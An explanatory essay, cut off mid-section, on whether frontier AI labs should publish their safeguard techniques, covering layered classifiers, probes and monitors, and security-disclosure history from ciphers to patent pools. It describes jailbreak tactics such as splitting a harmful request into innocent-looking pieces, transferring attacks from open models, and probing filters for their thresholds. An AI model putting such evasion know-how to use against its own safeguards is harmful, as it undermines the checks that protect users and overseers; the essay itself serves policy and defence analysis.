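# Should frontier AI labs stop publishing their defence techniques?

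## What defends a model served through an API, and what publishing a defence means

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable AI models. They mostly sell access through an API, an interface through which users send requests to a model that stays on the company's servers. The labs add defences, also called safeguards, to stop the model or its users from causing harm, or to stop outsiders from copying or misusing the model. They have described many of these defences in research papers and safety reports. Whether they should continue is disputed, because a paper that helps one company protect its model may also help an attacker get past the defence it describes.

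The dispute matters more as models become more dangerous when misused. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, states that with the right tools Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That summer, a jailbreak, meaning an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, had prompted US export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. In November, more than two dozen sources told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that the gap between AI power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Within a week, Anthropic delayed its newest model by six weeks to work on new protections,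 according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

### One request and the layers it meets

Suppose a user uploads a compiled program (one translated into machine code) and asks the model to find a security flaw in it. The user may be an engineer who maintains old software and has lost the source code. But people who want to break into someone else's system usually lack the source code too. For that reason, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic blocks this request on its general-access model but allows the same search in source code. Several layers of defence could block the request. Labs arrange these layers differently, and the system described below is a composite.

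The company can check which account sent a request before any system processes the text. Anthropic offers the same model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) under two names. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is for vetted people and organisations, so a vetted engineer might get an answer that a stranger would not. OpenAI also tightens safeguards for accounts that it assesses as higher risk. On those accounts, the model refuses most "dual-use" requests (those that could serve attack or defence) that it would normally allow.

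Next, an input classifier may check the request. A classifier is a separate model that judges whether a request or an answer is harmful. Anthropic trains its own on artificial examples generated from written rules, which allow, for instance, helping with college chemistry homework but not helping to make a Schedule 1 chemical. It is hard to decide which requests to block. In a post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign, and describes a "safety margin" around the harmful ones. The classifier blocks requests inside the margin even though they may be innocent, so widening it catches more attacks but also blocks more engineers with harmless requests.

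If the request gets through, the model itself may refuse it, because its developer has trained it to. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI runs the jailbreak tests in its system card on the model alone, without the production safeguards, so they measure one layer and give little information about the defences as a whole. For biology, OpenAI trains the refusals separately from the classifiers, so that the two are less likely to share a weakness.

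An activation probe can monitor the model while it works on a request. The probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal signals instead of its words. In Fable 5.1, a probe screens all traffic and passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a larger classifier, and the outputs of both determine whether to block it. This saves computing power because the probe needs little and most traffic never reaches the larger classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports one such combination that needed about a hundredth of the computing power of the separate classifier alone.

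An output classifier then reads the answer, often while the model is still writing it, and can cut it off partway. Ege Cakar, a Harvard student, wrote up a lecture in which Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, explained that this is done by a separate model because a language model produces text one small piece at a time and has difficulty censoring itself as it does so, whereas the separate model has only one job. A blocked request can still get an answer. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, most Claude applications send requests flagged for cybersecurity to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets that model's answer. OpenAI also runs a monitor that checks Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the model itself is overstepping its authority.

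The last layer of defence works after the model has answered. In 2025 Anthropic described how it runs more powerful classifiers offline on stored conversations to find jailbreaks that the faster checks missed. By default, Anthropic requires customers who use its Fable models to let it keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. A company that finds abuse can ban the account and fix the gap in its defences.

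A test of Fable 5.1 shows why a lab would want to review whole conversations. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm, spent roughly 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get the model to reproduce exploits for known flaws. It found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that works across a wide range of requests. In ten sessions, though, the testers split the job into pieces that each looked defensive or educational, and Anthropic's policy allowed every piece. Four of those sessions ended in a working exploit, but only after a second, weaker model had supplied the critical steps. OpenAI plans for the same tactic and assumes that a user may spread a harmful project over several sessions or accounts. At least in biology, it also worries less about any single answer that gets past one layer of defence, on the hypothesis that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help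 to do serious damage. The design depends heavily on that hypothesis, which lets a lab rely on layers that each fail sometimes.

### What an attacker can see, and what an attacker knows

Security researchers sort attackers by their access to the model. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual definitions. A white-box attacker fully knows the model's architecture, parameters and training data. A black-box attacker has limited access and does not know the parameters or training data.

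A white-box attacker might download an openly released model, run it at home, and use the model's internals to calculate which change to a question would make a refusal less likely. Nobody else can see this happening, and there is no account to ban. A black-box attacker can learn only from the model's replies, and might be an ordinary subscriber who gets a refusal, rewords the question and tries again. An attacker can also develop an attack on an open model and then try it on a closed one. In work on models of GPT-4's generation, Carlini put the success rate of such transferred attacks at between 20 and 80 per cent.

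An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. For example, an attacker who learns that a company's filter checks each message separately might spread a forbidden question over several harmless-looking messages. This attacker may have only a subscriber's account, so an attack can be both adaptive and black-box, meaning that it is made without access to the model's internals. Publishing a defence can teach outsiders how it works, but it doesn't let them see inside a model on a company's servers.

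Attackers can also learn about a defence by probing the model. OpenAI uses "adaptive" for automated attackers that probe a model and change their approach over several turns based on its answers, without a published description to guide them. Anthropic tests its safeguards with an automated attacker that can make up to 400 calls, is told each time whether a safeguard has blocked it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something different. Every block reveals a little about the defence behind it. So the harm from publishing a defence depends on how much the publication adds to what a patient attacker could find out by querying the model, and that will vary by defence.

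Eykholt and colleagues object to how researchers have used adaptive attackers to judge defences. Researchers had good reason to adopt this test, since many proposed defences failed against attackers who knew how they worked. But the usual test also gives the attacker unlimited queries to an isolated model, while a deployed model is a small part of a larger system that can detect the probing. A defence that fails such a test might still be worth having in a system with account checks and monitoring.

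### Four things a lab can disclose

A lab can disclose a defence's existence, method, test results or operating details. The method is the general design, as a research paper would describe it. The operating details are the thresholds, training data, weights and order of checks specific to the deployed defence.

Heron is an invented classifier that an invented lab uses against requests for malicious software. It is a small language model that the lab trained on examples a larger model wrote from a list of rules. It scores each exchange from 0 to 1 while the answer is being generated, and cuts the answer off if the score reaches 0.8. To save money, the lab has it read only the latest 5,000 words. In the lab's tests, Heron stopped 97 of 100 attacks in English and 88 of 100 in Welsh, and it interrupted one harmless exchange in 500.

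| What the lab discloses | What an attacker learns | What a rival lab learns | What a regulator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron exists | Talking the model into agreeing may not be enough | A competitor thinks such a filter worth its cost | The lab has a measure against this harm, which may or may not work |
| Its method | Heron reads answers as well as requests, so disguising the request alone may fail; how to build a rough imitation to practise on | Enough to build its own version | Whether the design suits the risk, and what to ask next |
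| Its test results | Roughly how many attempts to expect, and that Welsh is the weaker side | Whether the method is worth copying | Whether Heron meets a given standard, if the tests are sound |
| Its operating details | The 5,000-word limit and the score to stay under; with the weights, an exact copy to practise on | Training data it could reuse; the threshold is of little use on a different model | Whether the system in service matches the one on paper |

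A single average would be much less useful to an attacker than the Welsh figure, but a regulator would need the breakdown to check whether the lab had neglected some of its users.

Some operating details also do much more lasting damage than others when disclosed. Anyone who has Heron's weights can test wordings against it without sending the lab any requests, which makes the attack on that layer white-box. A leaked threshold does less lasting damage because the lab can change it the same day. The lab cannot take back a published method, but it can replace the defence.

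Real disclosures do not always fit into one row. Anthropic's account of how Fable 5.1 blocks harmful cyber use gives the order of the two checks, which is strictly an operating detail, but not the score at which the probe passes a conversation on. Its post on Fable 5 lists what the classifiers should and should not block, and reveals that the safety margin is wider than on earlier models, without giving a figure. A lab can even announce a defence but conceal from users when it is acting. The first version of the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5, in a passage that a reader copied to the forum Hacker News, disclosed safeguards that would make the model less effective at helping to develop rival frontier models, and added that these "will not be visible to the user". Two days after publication, Anthropic noted in the card's changelog that the passage had described an initial version of those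 safeguards.

### Who receives the information

A lab also chooses whom to tell. Anything it publishes can be read by attackers as well as customers, journalists and university researchers. Other labs can learn from public papers or through private channels. Auditors and outside testers can work under contracts that require confidentiality, and governments can receive material that nobody else sees.

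Labs already treat these audiences differently. OpenAI's public text on Astra's safeguards summarises an internal report that also contains details the company considers useful to attackers. OpenAI also wrote three biological misuse scenarios to test its defences, which it showed to selected third parties for criticism but did not make public. Anthropic published a redacted version of its August 2026 risk report. With industry partners, it has also drafted a 0-to-4 severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, so that developers and governments can discuss a particular jailbreak in the same terms. One of the scale's four measures is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A jailbreak that is already public gets the full score on this measure, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero.

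"Stop publishing defences" can therefore mean several different policies. A lab might publish its methods and results but withhold thresholds, weights and training data, which is close to what Anthropic did with Fable 5.1. It might publish results without methods and ask outsiders to trust the numbers. It might share methods only with other large labs and auditors, so that a small company or a university group would have to work them out alone. Or it might not even disclose that a defence exists, in which case the engineer with the old program couldn't know why the answer was so poor. An objection to one of these policies may not apply to another. The complaint that secrecy prevents outside checking is much stronger against a lab that hides its test results from auditors than against one that shows auditors everything and keeps a threshold out of its public report.

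## 1883 to 2005: when security engineers published designs and when they kept them secret

Before AI labs faced the question, engineers who protect messages, bank cards and software had argued for over a century about whether to publish their designs. Most came to favour publishing them, for reasons that go back to military ciphers.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the replaceable key

In January 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born language teacher in Paris, published six rules for military ciphers. One, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, was that a cipher's design must not need to be secret, so that it could fall into enemy hands without harm. The correspondents would still share a secret key, which under another rule they should be able to remember without notes and change whenever they liked. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later restated the principle as "The enemy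 knows the system being used". Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) quote that line in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, where they argue that AI developers should learn from this history. Researchers make a similar assumption when they test AI defences against an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works.

An army can tolerate the enemy learning how its cipher machine works if security depends on the keys, because keys are easy to replace. Suppose the army has sent the same machine to 500 posts, each with its own key. If the enemy captures one post's machine and key, it can read that post's messages until the army issues a new key, which might take a day. If security depended on the machine's design, the enemy could read everyone's messages until the army had designed a new machine and built and delivered 500 of them.

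Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a designer should assume that the enemy knows how the system works, but an army can follow it and still keep its cipher secret. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a well-built system may make it harder to attack, and object mainly to relying on secrecy. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, computer scientists at MIT, went further and made "open design" one of their principles for protecting information in computers. They argued that if protection depends on keys and passwords, many reviewers can examine the mechanism without weakening it. They also thought it unrealistic to expect a widely distributed design to stay secret.

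It is hard to say what would serve as the key in a learned defence. In Heron, the invented classifier, the threshold is easy to change, but it has few useful values, attackers can estimate it from what gets blocked, and moving it changes how many harmless answers the lab interrupts. The weights seem more promising because there are many of them and they stay on the lab's servers, but hiding them helps less than one might expect. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) explains why. An insider may leak the weights, or an attacker may send the model chosen queries, train a substitute on its replies, and practise attacks on the substitute. Attacks that beat the substitute often beat the original too, because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

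For the same reason, retraining Heron on the same data would be a poor substitute for changing a key. A new cipher key makes the old one useless for reading new messages, but many of the old attacks would probably still work on a retrained Heron, even though nearly every weight would change. A designer can also calculate the work needed to guess a key, but nobody can make a comparable calculation for Heron. A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, about 72 million billion, and an attacker must try half of them on average.

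### DES: a public cipher with a secret reason

In 1972 the US National Bureau of Standards (NBS) began looking for a cipher to protect sensitive but unclassified data. Military ciphers were still secret. *Data Encryption Standard*, a history by NBS's successor, NIST, records that NBS planned to publish everything except the key, so it wanted a cipher whose security depended only on the key. IBM submitted a design, NBS published the specification in March 1975, and the cipher became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

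DES encrypts 64 bits at a time in 16 rounds. In each round it combines half of the block with part of the key and feeds the result through eight lookup tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. Everything else in the cipher is linear, so badly chosen S-boxes would make it easy to break. NBS published the contents of the S-boxes, but IBM would not explain how it had chosen them.

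*Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) records that participants at an NBS workshop in September 1976 asked why the tables in the proposed Data Encryption Standard were not random. The designer replied that security required non-random tables, and that IBM had agreed not to publish its criteria because some of them, though independently derived, matched classified ones. One participant had studied the tables and found no weakness, but thought their structure might resemble one that could hide a trap door, a deliberate flaw that lets whoever planted it read the messages. Most participants accepted IBM's explanation and the workshop backed the standard, though outsiders, according to the report, could verify the cipher more easily if they had the criteria.

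Critics suspected the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency, which had advised IBM, of tampering with the design. In *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that NSA had not done so, though it had persuaded IBM that a shorter key was sufficient and had indirectly helped with the S-boxes. The committee's full study was classified, so the public had to take these conclusions on trust too.

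What IBM was hiding was an attack, now called differential cryptanalysis. In this attack, a codebreaker gets the target's machine to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and follows the difference between them. Suppose the two messages reach an S-box as a and b, and DES combines each with the same key bits k. It does this by exclusive-or (⊕), which gives 0 where two bits match and 1 where they differ. The difference between the two inputs is then

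(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

and the unknown key has dropped out.

S-boxes respond unevenly to these differences. When two inputs to one of them differ by 110100, for example, only eight of the 16 possible output differences occur, and one occurs in a quarter of all such pairs. A codebreaker can chain likely steps like this into a pattern that runs through most of the cipher, then encrypt pairs until one comes out with the predicted difference. That pair has probably followed the pattern, and it reveals part of the key.

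IBM's team knew all this by 1974, according to Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. Don Coppersmith had helped to design the S-boxes. The team limited how often any one output difference could occur, and arranged the wiring so that a difference would spread to more S-boxes in neighbouring rounds. The best pattern left to an attacker involved three S-boxes in every second round, and the team chose and ordered the tables to make it as unlikely as they could. Its probability in each of those rounds was

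7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 = 35/8192, or about 1 in 234.

The best version of the attack needs the pattern to hold for twelve rounds, so it must succeed six times, each with a chance of about 1 in 234. The chance of all six succeeding is about 1 in 160 trillion, so the attacker needs roughly 160 trillion chosen messages. The target's machine would have to encrypt more than a thousand terabytes of them.

Academics found the attack in stages. Bert den Boer used some of its ideas in 1988 against FEAL, a Japanese cipher. Adi Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES in 1989 without revealing how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. Biham and Shamir applied it widely in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (1990). They broke DES cut down to eight rounds in less than two minutes on a personal computer, but against all 16 rounds the first version of their attack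 was slower than trying every key. They also found that DES with random S-boxes was very easy to break, so the designer had told the truth in 1976.

Coppersmith then published the criteria. He wrote that IBM had kept them secret after discussions with NSA, because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many ciphers and weakened the US advantage over other countries in cryptography.

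### What the secrecy gained and cost

IBM's silence about differential cryptanalysis did little to protect DES, because the team had already hardened the cipher enough to make the attack impractical even for someone who knew about it. The silence kept the attack useful against other people's ciphers for about 16 years. It is not publicly known what intelligence the NSA gained from this, or whether foreign agencies had found the attack themselves. A lab that develops a filter against a little-known jailbreak may be in a similar position, because describing the filter would show readers what to try on models that lack one.

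Much of the harm from this secrecy fell on other designers, whom IBM and NSA could have warned in the 1970s. FEAL's creators had presented it as better than DES in several respects, but Biham and Shamir could break its eight-round version with fewer than 2,000 encrypted messages. GDES, a faster variant of DES that its designer had thought equally secure, could be broken in under 0.2 seconds.

Secrecy may also have let a gap in IBM's criteria go unnoticed. In the early 1990s Mitsuru Matsui developed linear cryptanalysis, which needed less text than the differential attack and worked on text the attacker had not chosen. IBM had made sure that no single output bit of an S-box was close to a linear function of the inputs. As far as Coppersmith could remember, it had not required the same of combinations of output bits, though doing so would have made DES more resistant to Matsui's attack. If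 IBM's criteria had been public in 1977, an outsider might have pointed this out, but there is no way to know.

Martin Hellman and colleagues at Stanford worked out several of the secret criteria from the published tables in 1976, but the attack itself did not appear in the open literature for more than a decade. At least in this case, outsiders could see parts of a defence for years without recognising the attack it was meant to stop.

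The silence also made people more suspicious of NSA. Many took it as a sign of a hidden weakness, and Coppersmith wrote his paper partly to dispel that idea. The agency had expected some distrust and had decided early on not to submit its own cipher when NBS was looking for one. "We felt there wouldn't be a lot of trust," one of its officials recalled in Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011).

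Publishing the DES cipher itself, though, had large benefits. It gave university researchers a serious design to attack, and Landau, a mathematician writing in 2000, credited it with helping to create a community of public cryptographers. By the time DES needed replacing, those cryptographers could design and analyse possible successors. NIST invited designs from anyone in 1997, received 21, and let outsiders analyse them. The main weakness of DES, its short 56-bit key, had been public all along. Critics complained about it in the 1970s, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that could find a key in about four and a half days.

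NIST's history concludes that "Security by obscurity does not work". It cites secret algorithms in mobile phones and DVD players that proved weak after they leaked or outsiders reverse-engineered them. DES supports a narrower conclusion, because its designers published everything an engineer needed to build it and withheld only the reasoning behind the design.

### Anderson: openness may help both sides equally

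In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued that if opening a system makes its flaws easier to find, this helps attackers and defenders equally under certain assumptions.

His argument uses a model from software testing. Suppose a program has many bugs, and a random test sets off bug i with a small probability Eᵢ. Testers remove each bug as they find it. After t tests, bug i is still there with a probability of about e^(−Eᵢt), so the chance that the next test fails is

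E(t) = Σ Eᵢ e^(−Eᵢt) ≈ K/t.

Each bug's contribution to the failure rate shrinks exponentially with testing. But testing tends to remove the common bugs first, so in a system with many bugs of different sizes, the total failure rate falls only as K/t, where t is the testing time and K is lower for code that was better to begin with. Doubling the testing therefore halves the failure rate. This fits the engineers' rule that a large system needs at least 100,000 hours of testing to run for 100,000 hours between failures.

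Now suppose the company hides the source code, which makes each bug λ times harder to find. If this slows only the attackers, their chance of success on each attempt drops to K/λt, and secrecy has helped. But if the testers have to work without the source code too, their t tests accomplish only as much as t/λ tests did before. The attackers' chance is then

K / (λ × t/λ) = K/t,

the same as in the open system. With λ at 5, a bug that used to take ten minutes to find takes 50. The testers leave more bugs behind, and the attackers have correspondingly more trouble finding them.

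One objection is that a company's own testers can see the source code. Anderson replied that a commercial product might have dozens of such testers and tens of thousands of outside ones, whose work would soon outweigh the insiders' advantage even if λ were 100. This reply is weaker for a lab that keeps a classifier on its own servers and tests it heavily with automated attackers. If insiders with full access do most of the useful testing, the first formula is more accurate and secrecy has some value.

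Anderson did not think that real systems met all the assumptions behind this result. A later version, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, lists them: there must be enough bugs for statistics to apply, the bugs must be independent of one another, testers must find them at random, and the company must fix each one immediately. Any advantage for openness or secrecy has to come from one of these assumptions failing, so he regarded the result mainly as a way to find out what matters in a given case.

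Known flaws can go unfixed for a long time. IBM used to fix bugs in its mainframe software only the eighth time somebody reported them, and customers may put off installing a fix for fear that it will break something else. Hostile testers find more flaws than paid ones do. When Sky TV encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany who could no longer watch it legally put considerable energy into breaking the system.

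A large number of bugs can also favour the attacker. Anderson imagined a system with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one bug and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, but the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is only one in a thousand.

The assumption that flaws are independent matters most for learned defences. Banks protected cash-machine PINs with special processors whose designs were fairly obscure. These processors went most of two decades without a known break, mostly because few people outside the industry examined them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Jailbreaks, especially universal ones, may also be related, so that finding one makes others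 easier to find.

### Swire: when a hidden defence works

Anderson's model treats attacks as a long search by many people. Some defences face only a few attackers, who get one try each. Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton White House, wanted a model that covered both cases. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, Swire (2004) told a mailing list of security researchers that experts say there is no security through obscurity, while the military says loose lips sink ships, and that he wanted to know when each was right.

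Swire's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) argues that whether disclosing a defence helps security depends on five things: how well the hidden defence works against a first attack, how many attacks there will be, how much an attacker learns from each, whether attackers share what they learn, and whether the defender can change the defence before the next attack. Swire rated these as high or low without giving numbers, which is why *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) called the model "semi-mathematical".

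Secrecy is clearly the right policy for a pit covered with branches on the path to a fort. The pit works very well on the first intruder, who discovers it only by falling in and may be unable to warn others. There will be few intruders, and the garrison can dig another pit somewhere else overnight. Publishing a map of the pits would teach the garrison nothing and would help attackers a great deal.

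A mass-market firewall, a program that filters a computer's network traffic, is close to the opposite case. An attacker can buy a copy and test it at home for as long as necessary. Even if its hidden rules stopped nine attempts in ten, and the attempts were independent, the attacker would need only about ten tries to get through. The attacker can then post the method online for thousands of others to use against any customer. The manufacturer can write a new rule, but it protects only those who install it. Hiding the design therefore delays attackers only briefly, while publishing it allows customers and researchers to report mistakes. A model behind an API has features of both cases, since attackers can try repeatedly but never get a copy.

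Dave Aitel, who ran the security company Immunity, rejected Swire's view that there is no necessary difference between physical and computer security. "Do you know if you got hacked today?" Aitel (2004) asked, and pointed out that anyone would notice a stolen chair. His objection does not refute the model, but it shows that defenders benefit from being able to change a defence only if they notice attacks, as the garrison does when it sees who is in the pit.

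Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, which Swire treated separately in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*. It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is protecting its security or its commercial interests. Microsoft's antitrust settlement with the US government required it to give competitors information about its interfaces, except where disclosure might harm security. Anderson remarked drily that the company was now finding many more parts of its systems relevant to security than it had before.

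### Spam filters

Spam filters were among the first learned defences in everyday use, and their designers published freely. In August 2002 the programmer Paul Graham posted *A Plan for Spam*, an essay describing a filter that learned from each user's mail how often each word appeared in spam and in wanted messages. Spammers could read the essay too, but the word counts differed from one user to the next, and Graham thought this would make it hard to tune a message to get past everybody's filter.

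These private counts come closer to a cipher key than anything in Heron, because each user has a different set and losing one does not expose the rest. They are only partly secret, though, since most people's ordinary mail has many words in common. In 2005 Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek tested whether spammers could get past filters by adding innocent words to their messages. Without any feedback from the filter, adding 150 words or fewer got half of the blocked spam through. When the spammer could send test messages and see which ones passed, 30 words were enough. Hiding the operating details made the attack more work but did not prevent it, and being able to query the filter removed most of that protection.

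### How coordinated disclosure arose

Publishing a flaw raises a more urgent problem than publishing a design, because an attacker may be able to use the flaw the same day. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, researchers shared flaws through mailing lists and online magazines, and Bugtraq became the best known of these. Some researchers practised full disclosure, which meant giving everyone all the details at once. Users learned that they were at risk, but attackers also learned of the flaws, often before a fix existed.

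Telling only the manufacturer often achieved nothing. In the experience of Anderson's group, makers of security products preferred to keep quiet about bugs and issued fixes only when forced to, such as by television coverage. Managers who had promised their bosses or customers complete protection did not want to issue a patch that proved them wrong. Some companies went to court. In February 2003 Citibank obtained an injunction to stop people reporting flaws in cash-machine systems, which Anderson and two colleagues had disclosed as expert witnesses at a trial. The researchers had published a report on their attacks in the days before the hearing, and readers downloaded it more than 110,000 times.

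Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the researcher tells the manufacturer about a flaw privately and publishes it after a delay. In 2000 the CERT Coordination Center, a US clearing house for reports of security flaws, adopted a standard delay of 45 days, whether or not a fix was ready. The deadline matters because, in Anderson's words, "without the threat of eventual disclosure, little may get done". Even a deadline does not always work, however. His group once gave a company nine months, and the company spent all of it arguing internally about which department was to blame.

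Economists and security researchers still disagreed about how long to wait before disclosing a flaw. Eric Rescorla argued in 2004 for waiting longer, because he had found that the supply of undiscovered flaws in a product shrank very slowly, if at all. Fixing one flaw therefore made the product little safer, while announcing it made every unpatched computer easy to attack. Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu wanted either faster disclosure or more legal liability for manufacturers. Anderson noted that most network attacks at the time used flaws for which a patch was already available, which supports Rescorla's worry about unpatched machines. That danger depends on how slowly customers install fixes, so it is much smaller for a company that runs its software only on its own servers and can update it for everyone at once.

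## 1917 to 2025: how companies have shared protective inventions

When a company publishes a protective invention, its rivals can read about it as well as attackers, and a company that paid to develop the invention may prefer to keep the benefit to itself. Since at least 1917, manufacturers have tried various ways of sharing such inventions with each other, with mixed results.

### Who may use an invention, and who learns how it works

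A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention, usually for 20 years from the date of the application. In return, the owner must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, and patent offices normally publish the description after 18 months. A company that prefers to keep its invention a trade secret tells only people who have agreed not to disclose it. The law then protects the secret against theft and breach of confidence, but not against someone who has the same idea independently or works it out by taking the product apart.

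Companies can also publish their inventions. Some do so to stop a rival from patenting the same idea later and demanding payment, since patent offices refuse patents on what is already known. IBM ran a journal largely for this purpose from 1958 to 1998. Companies that hold patents can sign a cross-licence, which lets each use the other's patents, or put them into a pool that all members may use.

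| Choice | Who may use the invention | Who learns how it works |
|---|---|---|
| Patent | The owner and anyone it licenses | Everyone |
| Trade secret | The owner, anyone it allows, and anyone who works it out independently | The owner and the people it tells |
| Open publication | Everyone, unless somebody holds a patent on it | Everyone |
| Defensive publication | Everyone, and nobody can patent it afterwards | Everyone in principle, though few may read it |
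| Cross-licence | The companies that sign | Everyone, except for any unpatented know-how the companies exchange |
| Patent pool | Members, and sometimes outsiders who pay | Everyone, with the same exception |

A patent is a poor way to protect a defence from attackers. If the lab that built Heron, the invented classifier, patented it, an attacker could read the patent and practise against a home-made copy without needing a licence. A rival would need permission to use the design, but the lab would find it hard to catch one that used it without permission, because the rival's classifier would run on the rival's own servers. To share the design with rivals but not attackers, the lab would have to share it as a trade secret, under contract.

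### The aircraft pool of 1917

The Wright brothers patented a way to control an aeroplane's roll by twisting its wings. Their competitor Glenn Curtiss used hinged flaps instead, and by 1915 so did every manufacturer, but the Wrights claimed that their patent covered flaps too. Bittlingmayer (1988) recounts the dispute in *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement*. The Wrights sued in 1909, and Orville Wright won in 1914. Curtiss's lawyer then had him make a small change to the controls, so the litigation had to start again. As the United States prepared to enter the First World War, the Wrights' successor company was demanding $1,000 per aeroplane, and some manufacturers were reluctant to take government contracts in case it sued them.

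The government proposed a patent pool. The Wright company held out for large royalties until Congress passed legislation that would have let the government take over the patents. Under the agreement, members could use one another's patents on aircraft structures, but not on engines or instruments. Members paid $200 for each aeroplane they built, of which $135 went to the Wright company and $40 to Curtiss, up to $2 million each. Members could use later patents for free unless three arbitrators decided that one was a major advance. Of the 159 patents that came before them between 1929 and 1935, the arbitrators refused payment for 87 and awarded cash for 51.

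Bittlingmayer explains why companies might agree to this. They will share patents freely when each expects to gain more from using the others' patents than it loses by not charging for its own. Let G be what a company's patents are worth to the other members, and H what their patents are worth to it. If everyone charges royalties, the company collects a fraction α of G, and after paying its own royalties it keeps a fraction β of H. If everyone shares freely, it keeps all of H and collects nothing. It may also lose an amount L, because its own invention is worth less to it once rivals can use it. The company should share if

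H > αG + βH + L.

Royalties lose part of the possible gain because some companies will do without an invention they have to pay for. In Bittlingmayer's example α and β are both 3/8, so a quarter of the gain is lost. Suppose each of three manufacturers has patents worth $8 million to each of the other two, which makes G and H both $16 million. With royalties, a manufacturer collects $6 million from the others and keeps $6 million of its gain from using their patents, for a total of $12 million. With free sharing it gets $16 million, so it should join the pool as long as L is below $4 million. L is likely to be small for something every aeroplane needs, and large for an invention that brings in customers by itself.

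Historians disagree about how voluntary the aircraft pool was and whether the industry needed it. In *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, Katznelson and Howells (2015) argue that the patents had not blocked manufacturers, since the government was the main buyer, and that officials invented the problem and used it to take control of the Wright and Curtiss patents. If they are right, the pool is weak evidence that rivals will share inventions voluntarily.

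It is also unclear whether sharing slowed later invention. A company has less reason to pay for research if its competitors will get the results free. *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?* reports that while an earlier pool for sewing machines was active, both members and outsiders patented less and the machines improved more slowly. Both trends reversed after the pool dissolved. Critics attacked the aircraft pool as an "air trust" from the start, according to *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma*. In 1972 the Justice Department sued its members for reducing competition in research, and a settlement ended the pool in 1975.

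Bittlingmayer doubts the government's case. The pool's new patents made up under 8 per cent of US aerospace patents between 1968 and 1972, and its members competed fiercely. The share of Douglas aircraft in the US passenger fleet rose from zero in 1932 to 93 per cent in 1944, then fell to 27 per cent by 1965. These figures show that the pool did not stop manufacturers from competing, but not whether its members would have invented more without it.

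### Bell Labs teaches its competitors to make transistors

Bell Labs shared the transistor unusually thoroughly, although it was an electronic switch and amplifier rather than a protective invention. Bell Labs researchers built the first one in December 1947 and demonstrated it to US military officers the following June, a week before the public announcement. The military did not classify it.

The patents and scientific papers explained how a transistor worked, but a company also needed to know how to purify the germanium and grow the crystals. In April 1952 Bell Labs taught these skills to engineers from about 40 companies that had each paid a $25,000 advance on royalties. The course lasted more than a week and included a visit to a transistor factory. Bell Labs also gave the companies detailed written instructions. Its licensees soon included Texas Instruments and the Japanese company later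 called Sony.

In the terms used here for AI defences, Bell Labs had published the method and sold the operating details to licensees. Its parent, AT&T, could share generously because it made its money from a telephone monopoly and would benefit if other companies made better and cheaper components, so its L in Bittlingmayer's formula was small. AT&T also had a legal reason. The Justice Department had sued it in 1949 for monopolising telephone equipment, and a company that licensed its inventions widely looked less like a monopolist. When AT&T settled the case in 1956, it had to license its existing patents to nearly all US applicants without charge.

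### Volvo's seat belt

In 1959 Volvo began selling cars with a seat belt designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin. Earlier belts often crossed only the lap, which left the upper body free to swing forward in a crash. Bohlin's belt had one strap across the lap and another across the chest, joined beside the hip so that the belt stayed in place and the wearer could fasten it with one hand. Volvo patented the design but let other carmakers use it for free.

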